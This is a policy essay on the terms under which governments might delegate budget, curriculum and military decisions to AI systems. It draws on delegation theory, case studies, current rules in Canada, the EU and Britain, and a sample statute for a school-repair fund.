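Mistakes that many regions make at once may do more damage than scattered ones, even if the average number of mistakes is the same. If two of 50 regions misjudge the state of their school roofs, the other 48 can lend them engineers and temporary classrooms, but if all 50 do so at once, none will have any to spare.

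Real regions fall somewhere between these extremes. If the errors of any two regions have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of flawed regions is

50 × 0.04 × 0.96 × (1 + 49ρ).

The standard deviation is 1.4 regions when the errors are independent, 4.6 when ρ is 0.2 and 9.8 when all regions share the same flaw. Human officials share errors too, because they follow the same national guidance and often have the same training.

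Buying from different companies may reduce the correlation between systems' errors less than a government hopes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that decision-makers who shared training data failed the same people more consistently. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, depending on how each user adapted it. Many regions also have little choice of supplier. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes that few decision-makers can afford to build their own systems.

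A shared model can do harm even without a sudden failure. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate for any one of them alone. For example, if two employers rank applicants separately, one may hire a good candidate whom the other underrated. If they share a ranking that underrates her, both may miss her. The effect seems less relevant to regions that divide their own budgets and do not choose from the same pool.

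A flaw shared by many regions is likely to be noticed sooner than a flaw in only one, and a government can repair it everywhere at once. Suppose each affected region independently has a 10 per cent chance a year of noticing the flaw. If 50 regions share it, the chance that at least one notices within a year is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent. If two regions have separate flaws, each will take ten years on average to notice its own, and repairing one won't fix the other.

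This calculation assumes that regions notice flaws independently. But regions often discover flaws by comparing themselves with their neighbours, which does not help if they all have the same flaw. A region that notices a flaw must also be able to get the model changed. The Australian government could have stopped averaging for everyone in a day, and it had hundreds of rulings that explained why it should.

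*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against condemning shared algorithms by analogy with farms that grow a single crop. It expresses doubt that sharing an algorithm raises the risk of shutting the same people out everywhere. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that equally accurate models often disagree about individual cases. A ministry that relies on one main model could therefore run a second and have officials investigate where the two disagree, though this would miss any flaw that both models share.

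### How long mistakes last in each field

The table compares how soon a mistake is likely to show in the three fields and how much a government can undo.

| Field | When a mistake may show | What a government can undo | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public spending | Months for a missed payment, years for neglected buildings | Next year's division, and some payments already made | Closed services, lost staff and harm to people who went without |
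| Curricula | Years, sometimes after pupils leave school | Lessons for later pupils | What earlier pupils did not learn |
| Military deployment | Minutes to months | The position of forces that have not yet fought | Deaths, and a war the other side will not stop |

A yearly budget gives parliament a chance to correct mistakes every year, but some mistakes may take longer than that to show. If an AI system cuts roof maintenance, the accounts look better for several years before the leaks begin. Parliament may have approved the same cut five times by then. It can restore the money, but repairing a neglected roof often costs more than maintaining it.

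Delay in finding a mistake matters more in education because a new group of pupils is affected each year. Suppose a country has 100,000 children in each year group, and a reading course for six-year-olds has a flaw that shows only in exams at sixteen. About a million children will have started the course before the first results arrive. The ministry can then change the course for the next group and offer extra lessons to the others, but it cannot undo the flaw's effects on up to ten years of their schooling. Testing reading at seven would shorten the delay if a test could detect those effects at that age.

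A government can recall a fleet within hours but may be unable to restore the earlier situation if the other side has mobilised in response. Military plans can also be hard to change once they are under way. On 1 August 1914 the German emperor, Wilhelm II, wanted to turn his army from France towards Russia. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that nobody could improvise the movement of so many men. The head of the army's railway section later argued that it could have been done. The emperor had the formal authority to change the plan but could not check whether his staff were right. A leader who depends on planning software could face the same difficulty.

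Governments also get fewer chances to learn from the kinds of decisions that are hardest to reverse. A country passes ten budgets in a decade, but it may revise its history curriculum once and fight no wars. A good record in small, frequent decisions is therefore weak evidence of how an AI system would perform in a major crisis. Popper preferred many small reforms to one grand plan, but that approach suits school funding much better than a decision to go to war.

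### Testing a system on real decisions

In a shadow run, a system produces decisions while officials continue to make the real ones. A ministry could run an allocator this way for three years and compare its cost forecasts with actual costs. A few weeks might have been enough to test Robodebt. Officials could have applied averaging to 1,000 old files for which they already had fortnightly payslips, then counted the false debts. The department ran pilots in 2015 but expanded the scheme without properly evaluating them.

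A shadow run cannot show how people will behave once the system's decisions count. For example, inspectors have no reason to exaggerate the number of unsafe schools to an allocator until it controls money. A shadow run also reveals little about the results of choices that officials did not make. If the allocator would have kept a school open but the ministry closed it, nobody learns whether the roof would have held. Similarly, a military staff can compare a model's plan with its own, but only one of the plans can be tested in combat.

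A randomised rollout puts the system in charge in some places first, chosen by lot. If 25 of 50 regions start this year and the rest start later, the two groups should be similar on average apart from the system. Researchers can then attribute a difference in results to the system more confidently than if the keenest regions had volunteered. The method suits tutoring software and parts of public spending, but not decisions to go to war, which a government cannot assign by lot.

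A trial that assigns regions at random can still miss rare failures. If each of the 25 regions has an independent 4 per cent chance of a serious failure in the trial year, the trial will show no failures 36 per cent of the time. If the regions share a model that has a 4 per cent chance of failing in all of them, it will show none 96 per cent of the time. A short trial can also miss slow effects, such as the loss of staff expertise. If the early regions gain money that the later ones lose, the comparison will exaggerate the benefit of using the system everywhere.

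A government can also keep some people doing the work without AI. Each year, budget officials could work out 100 randomly chosen lines of a 2,000-line budget before seeing the system's figures. This would preserve some of their skill and give auditors figures to compare with the system's. But the officials wouldn't practise preparing a whole budget, and they may take less care if nobody uses their figures. Officials also need the authority to act on what they find. Australia kept its aged-care assessors and their expertise, but they could not correct a result they thought was wrong.

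Senegal's tax authority tested a transparent risk-scoring algorithm by having it choose half of the firms for the year's audit programme while inspectors chose the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Pierre Bachas, Anne Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that inspectors were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits chosen by the algorithm than the ones they had chosen themselves, and that the algorithm's audits detected 89 per cent less tax evasion. The algorithm did not reduce corruption either.

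If the authority had let the algorithm choose every firm, it might have attributed the fall in detected evasion to the economy or to more honest taxpayers. The comparison has limits, because inspectors carried out both kinds of audit and may have worked harder on the cases they had picked. The algorithm was also a simple score, but the researchers estimate that machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately, partly because the authority's data were poor and its inspectors knew things about firms that were not in the data.

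## What a sound delegation would require

A trial can show whether a system works, but parliament still has to decide which choices to hand over and on what terms. Democracies have long delegated such choices to people and formulas. Central bankers set interest rates, commissions have picked military bases to close, and formulas divide money among schools.

### When to take a choice away from politicians

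Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed tests in his book *Unelected Power* (2018) for delegating decisions to agencies that neither ministers nor legislators direct from day to day. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, his summary for The Regulatory Review, he says expertise alone can't justify this independence, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. He finds a better reason in helping governments keep their promises. For example, a government that promises low inflation may be tempted to cut interest rates before an election. An official who doesn't need votes, and whose reputation depends on low inflation, can keep the promise more easily.

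Tucker adds three conditions. The legislature must be able to state the goal clearly enough for the public to check progress. The goal must have wide and settled support. And the agency must not have to make big choices about basic values or about who gains and who loses. He notes that hardly anyone campaigns for high inflation, while environmental policy divides people. He also argues that no neat line separates politics from administration, so legislators have to debate where each choice belongs.

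The commitment argument works differently for software than for a central banker. Software has no reputation to protect, but it will pursue the same objective before and after an election, provided nobody changes that objective. Delegating to it therefore doesn't commit a minister to a policy if she can rewrite the system's instructions in an afternoon.

The economists Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), compare the incentives of the two kinds of decision-maker. In their model, a policy's result is the sum of the decision-maker's ability, her effort and luck. A senior official wants her profession to think as highly as possible of her ability. A politician only needs a result good enough for re-election. Let *s*² be the variance of ability among possible decision-makers and *v*² the variance of luck. If the cost of effort *a* is *a*²/2 and both rewards have a value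 of 1, then

official's effort = *s*² / (*s*² + *v*²),

politician's effort = 1 / √(2π(*s*² + *v*²)).

With *v* at 1, if people differ little in ability (*s* = 0.5), the official's effort is 0.20 and the politician's is 0.36. If they differ a lot (*s* = 2), the figures are 0.80 and 0.18. A good result is then strong evidence of talent, so the official works harder to get one. The politician works less because her effort makes less difference to whether she is re-elected. The exact figures depend on how much each of them values the reward, but the direction of these changes does not. The model therefore supports giving difficult technical work to officials.

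This part of the argument hardly applies to AI, because a model has no career and does not make less effort when voters are easy to please. The company that sells the model has a reputation, but it has little reason to improve the model if the buyer cannot judge its work.

In the model's account of dividing money, a decision-maker shares a sum among three voters. A politician who needs two votes gives half to each of two voters and nothing to the third. An official judged only on the size of the total has no reason to favour anyone. Voters who don't know whether the politician would favour them prefer the official, as long as someone can instruct her to divide the money fairly. If her division would be arbitrary, cautious voters prefer the politician, who always gives money to two of the three. Politicians want to keep the task in either case, because it helps them win elections.

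Alesina and Tabellini cite some evidence from India, where an independent Finance Commission divided revenue among the states and a Planning Commission that included politicians did a similar job. A 2005 study by Stuti Khemani found that the Finance Commission's transfers matched the stated aims of fairness better than the Planning Commission's did.

Tucker would keep big distributive choices with politicians, while Alesina and Tabellini think voters may be better off delegating them. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Alesina and Tabellini define "fair" in their model as equal shares. In a real budget, people disagree about what is fair, and Tucker wants legislators to decide that. Once legislators have written down what counts as fair, both arguments support letting someone else apply it.

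### Central banks, base closures and a school formula

The British government sets an inflation target, now 2 per cent, and a nine-member committee at the Bank of England sets the interest rate to meet it. The committee publishes its votes and reasons, and its members answer questions from members of parliament. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in an open letter to the finance minister. In an extreme emergency the Treasury can give the Bank orders about interest rates, but parliament must approve this.

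These rules did not stop inflation from rising far above the Bank's target, to 11.1 per cent in October 2022. Critics said the Bank had raised rates too late, although much of the rise in inflation came from energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. Critics also objected to the Bank's purchases of government bonds from 2009, which raised the prices of shares and houses and so helped people who already owned them. Parliament had given the Bank a goal for inflation, and in pursuing it the Bank changed the distribution of wealth. Tucker himself wants central banks to do a little less. He would bar them from lending to fundamentally insolvent firms and from steering credit to chosen parts of the economy.

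Congress used a different method to close military bases. Most members agreed that the country had too many, but each fought to keep the one in her own district, and for a decade almost none closed. Between 1988 and 2005, five commissions recommended which bases to close. From 1991, the Pentagon proposed a list based on published criteria. The commission held public hearings and could change the list only where the Pentagon had departed substantially from those criteria or from its plan for the size of the forces. The President then had to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepted it, it took effect unless Congress passed a law within 45 days rejecting all of it.

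The arrangement that kept anyone from saving one base by trading votes also made a single mistake hard to correct. Courts offered little help. In 1994 the Supreme Court refused to review the decision to close the Philadelphia naval shipyard. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the cost of the last round had grown from a planned $21 billion to about $35 billion, and that expected savings over twenty years had fallen from about $36 billion to $10 billion. Congress has not agreed to another round since.

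An all-or-nothing vote would be a poor way to approve an AI system's list of repairs. If 45 of 900 proposed repairs were mistakes, parliament could stop them only by rejecting the 855 good ones too. It seems better to let an official change single items, as long as she has to publish her reasons, because publication makes favours harder to hide.

England has used a national formula for school funding since 2018. Ministers publish the basic amount for each pupil and the additional amounts for poverty, low attainment or a remote location, and local councils can adjust the results within limits. Ministers answer to parliament for the formula and can change any value for the following year.

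People can argue about the values because they are public. In 2021 the National Audit Office found that funding per pupil in the most deprived fifth of schools had fallen by 1.2 per cent in real terms over three years, while in the least deprived fifth it had risen by 2.9 per cent. One reason was that ministers had guaranteed every school a minimum sum per pupil. Critics could point to that rule and demand a different one.

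Publishing the formula did less to expose an error in the data. In October 2023 the education department announced that it had used a wrong forecast of pupil numbers, which would have made the following year's allocations about £370 million too high. The department caught the error before it paid the money, but after schools had begun to plan with the allocations. Few of the parents and members of parliament who could read the formula could have checked the forecast.

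### Which choices pass

The table applies Tucker's three conditions to two tasks in each field.

| Task | Can parliament state a goal and check it? | Is there wide agreement on it? | Does it avoid big choices about values, winners and losers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a fixed fund for school repairs | Yes, such as days of schooling lost to unsafe buildings | Yes | Yes, if parliament guarantees each region a minimum |
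| Setting the national budget | No | No | No |
| Positioning military supplies | Yes, such as delivery times and cost | Mostly | Yes, within existing depots |
| Starting a military deployment | Rarely | Often not | No |
| Sequencing a pupil's lessons | Yes, mastery of set skills | Mostly | Yes, if every pupil reaches the required topics |
| Setting national standards | Only in part | No | No |

The repair fund, the supplies and the lessons qualify for delegation only because someone else has already made the harder choices. Without the limits in the last column, an optimiser could again leave the south with nothing, and a tutor could let slower pupils miss the lessons on the constitution. Some decisions about supplies would not qualify either. Moving ammunition between two depots at home is logistics, but moving it to an ally's border may look like preparation for an attack. A law could let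 software choose among existing depots and require a minister to approve any move abroad.

Tucker requires a commitment problem, as well as the three conditions, to justify taking a task away from officials. The repair fund has one, because ministers may prefer new buildings they can open in front of cameras, or repairs in districts they need to win. Choosing depots involves no similar temptation, so a logistics officer could keep the decision and take the software's advice.

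The need to hold governments to their promises could justify automating some choices that otherwise fail the requirements for sound delegation. In 1997 the economist Alan Blinder argued for giving some tax policy to an independent agency, because governments break promises about taxes as well as about inflation. Tucker replies that this reasoning would justify delegating almost everything, and that the public does not want unelected bodies making large distributive choices. Even with automation, parliament would have to decide how much weight to give pensions relative to schools.

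The same is true of deployment. A promise to defend an ally would be more credible if troops moved automatically when an enemy crossed the border. But legislators writing such a law cannot know in advance whether a reported crossing will be an invasion, an accident or a false alarm, and soldiers may die before anyone finds out.

Tucker's three conditions do not cover how easily a government can reverse a mistake. The omission hardly matters for the repair fund, which parliament can redirect next year, but a military deployment is harder to reverse, which is another reason to keep people in charge of starting one.

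### What current rules cover

Canada's rules for automated decisions are among the most detailed. They apply to federal software that makes or supports a decision about a person or business, even if an officer makes the final choice. A department first completes a questionnaire, described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and the percentage scored determines which of four levels the system is assigned. The questions cover how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them.

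The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* allows systems at levels I and II to make decisions without a person. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and a level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Departments must test systems for bias, publish the assessment, explain refusals and tell people how to challenge them. Amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

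The scoring has two odd features. First, a department can earn up to 75 more points by describing its safeguards, and if it earns at least 60 of them, 15 per cent comes off the risk score. A system with 90 risk points scores 53 per cent and is at level III. With the deduction it scores 45 per cent and drops to level II, where no person has to make the final decision. Second, a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, which makes a poorly understood system look safer when the question is about risk.

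The larger gap is in what the rules cover. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits them to administrative decisions, which directly affect the rights, privileges or interests of particular people or businesses. It only encourages departments to follow the directive for systems that support policy decisions. The directive does not apply to the armed forces or national security systems. A system that helps to cut the whole benefits budget would therefore probably not have to meet the requirements, although one that rejects a single family's claim would.

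The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to risk. Eight bans, including one on social scoring, have applied since February 2025. A ninth, on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026. Legislators amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties for high-risk uses such as education and credit scoring will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

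Once those duties apply, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that a person can understand, override and stop them. The people overseeing a system must be aware of automation bias. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists systems that affect access to education or essential public services among the high-risk uses. The Act's own list also includes systems that assess pupils' learning to steer it, which should cover many adaptive tutors. That list does not include systems that divide a national budget or a repair fund.

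The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public or private body. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives reasons including member states' own responsibility for national security and the role of international law in defence. The word "exclusively" makes some cases difficult. If a transport ministry and an army use the same planning software, the Act may cover the ministry's use but not the army's. A writer on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog warns that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover.

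These rules focus on individuals partly because governments have mostly used AI on individual cases. *Algorithmic Government* (Henderson and Scrimgeour, 2026) cites an analysis of 250 European cases, relatively few of which involved systems that assisted policy decisions.

In July 2026, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha of Stellenbosch University in South Africa published *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, which addresses policymaking directly. The principles are control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. The paper says that an institution should stay able to do the work without the model and choose its model deliberately instead of accepting a supplier's defaults. Officials should check the model's output against original sources, and a named person should answer for each decision. Disclosure should be fuller when a model has shaped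 a policy's substance than when it has only tidied the wording.

These principles are good habits, and the first would have helped the finance ministry that lost two-thirds of its analysts. But they are voluntary, with no regulator, appeal or end date. They also depend on officials having more than 72 seconds to verify each figure from the model.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November 2026 for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" for a Manchester Compact, which Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to agree to. Under these, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and the public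 should be confident that AI serves good ends. Britain's AI Security Institute said the same day that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The proposal is aimed mainly at AI companies and does not specify which decisions governments themselves may hand to AI. A country could sign the compact and still let a minister approve a whole AI-written budget in an afternoon, because she could formally step in.

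| Rule | Dividing a repair fund | Sending troops | Sequencing lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Probably voluntary | Not covered | Not covered in provincial schools |
| EU AI Act | Not listed as high-risk | Excluded | Probably high-risk from December 2027 |
| CRAFT principles | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary guidance on policy advice | Not their subject |
| Britain's proposal | General principle of control | General principle of control | General principle of control |

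### A law for one repair fund

A parliament that wanted to delegate the repair fund would therefore have to write most of the terms itself. Suppose the fund is 300 million a year and the country has the same three regions as before, with 200,000 pupils in the north, 300,000 on the coast and 100,000 in the south. The law might read as follows.

1. The system shall choose the repairs that prevent the most pupil-days of lost schooling over the next ten years. The ministry shall publish this objective, the data and the method of estimating lost days. Only Parliament may change the objective.
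2. The system may allocate 285 million a year, for repairs only. Each region shall receive at least half of what it would get if the 300 million followed pupil numbers. No school shall receive more than 3 million. The remaining 15 million is a reserve for appeals and emergencies.
3. For two years the system shall only advise. It may then begin to decide if the Auditor General reports that it judged the condition of a random sample of buildings better than the ministry's inspectors did, and Parliament votes to proceed.
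4. The ministry shall keep every version of the system, with its data and results, for ten years. The Auditor General may run any version, and shall each year send engineers to 200 randomly chosen schools, including schools that received nothing.
5. The Director of School Buildings shall publish the list of repairs 60 days before it takes effect. She may change any item or halt the list, and shall publish her reasons. If she halts it, the 285 million shall follow pupil numbers.
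6. A school may appeal within 30 days of publication. An engineer who has not seen the system's assessment shall visit the school and decide the appeal. If the appeal reveals an error that could affect other schools, the ministry shall check them all.
7. These powers end four years after the system begins to decide, unless Parliament renews them. Before the ministry installs a new model, the Auditor General shall repeat the comparison in clause 3.
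8. The Director answers to Parliament for every allocation, and the law treats the system's list as her decision.

The system would decide subject to veto, one of the five degrees of delegation, because the money moves if the Director does nothing. Her power to overrule the system should help such a law survive a nondelegation challenge in the United States. Clause 8 lets schools rely on the list, whereas the taxpayer in the Australian case could not rely on his letter.

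Clause 2 guarantees the north 50 million, the coast 75 million and the south 25 million. The system can move the other 135 million wherever it would prevent the most lost schooling. Parliament has then settled the largest question about who gets the money, but not all of them. The objective counts pupils, so closing a village school with 60 pupils for a day counts for a twentieth as much as closing a town school with 1,200. Members might not notice this in the text, but they would see it in the lists from the two advisory years, when they could still add a minimum for small schools.

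Clause 5 works only if the Director has people to check the list. If the list contains 900 repairs and each check takes ten minutes, two engineers need about two working weeks, well within the 60 days. If the ministry later cuts their posts, the clause will protect much less, even though its wording hasn't changed. Parliament could require the Director to report each year how many items her staff have checked. Her staff could also record their own judgment on a sample of the repairs before seeing the system's, as Henderson and Scrimgeour recommend.

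The contract with the supplier matters as much as the statute. Henderson and Scrimgeour want governments to secure the right to inspect a model and to move it to another provider. Clause 4 would be useless if the supplier could refuse to hand over last year's version. Santoro adds that, before winning a contract, suppliers should have to show how their system stays within its limits.

Clause 6 would have changed Robodebt most, because the Australian department applied each ruling only to the case concerned. Under this clause, one successful appeal about a faulty data source would oblige the ministry to check every school the source covers. The ministry might try to avoid this by calling each error a special case, so the Auditor General should review the appeals as well.

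### Whether the terms cancel the gain

A minister could object that under this law the government would pay for AI and get a slower ministry with more paperwork. The system can divide the fund in an hour, but the law requires a two-year trial and then a 60-day wait. The appeals and audits would also need engineers who could otherwise be inspecting roofs.

The size of the loss depends on how long the ministry takes now. If it takes six months to survey buildings and bargain with regions, the new law still saves four months. If it takes only ten weeks, the law saves about ten days, and speed would be a poor reason to buy the system. But the main promised gain is a better choice of which roofs to repair. Most roofs decay over years, so a good list that takes effect in two months is worth more than a careless one today. If a ceiling starts to fall in, the Director can pay for the repair from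 the reserve the same day.

If the system would save 20,000 more pupil-days a year than the ministry does, waiting two years for the trial to finish could lose 40,000. The loss should be smaller in practice, because inspectors can act on any of the system's warnings that they find convincing. Parliament could also shorten the trial for a system that had already done well in another country with similar buildings and records.

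Overrides may also do harm, because the Director might reject good advice, as the caseworkers in Los Angeles did. The Auditor General could send engineers to a sample of the schools where the Director changed the list and publish whether the changes helped. If they mostly did harm, Parliament could narrow the Director's power to make changes when it renews the law, but keep her right to halt the list.

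These terms are too slow for some work. An army moving fuel to a unit under attack cannot wait 30 days for appeals. Santoro argues that governments should rely less on reviewing an AI system's results and more on limits set beforehand, covering its objective, its data, when it may act alone and when it must pause. A general could let software move fuel among named depots without approval for each shipment, as long as it keeps a minimum stock in each depot and stops and calls an officer if its forecasts go badly wrong. Auditors could examine the records after the battle.

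For slower work, a ministry can compare the cost of the checks with what the system saves. If the checks cost more, it should keep its inspectors and divide the money by a published formula.
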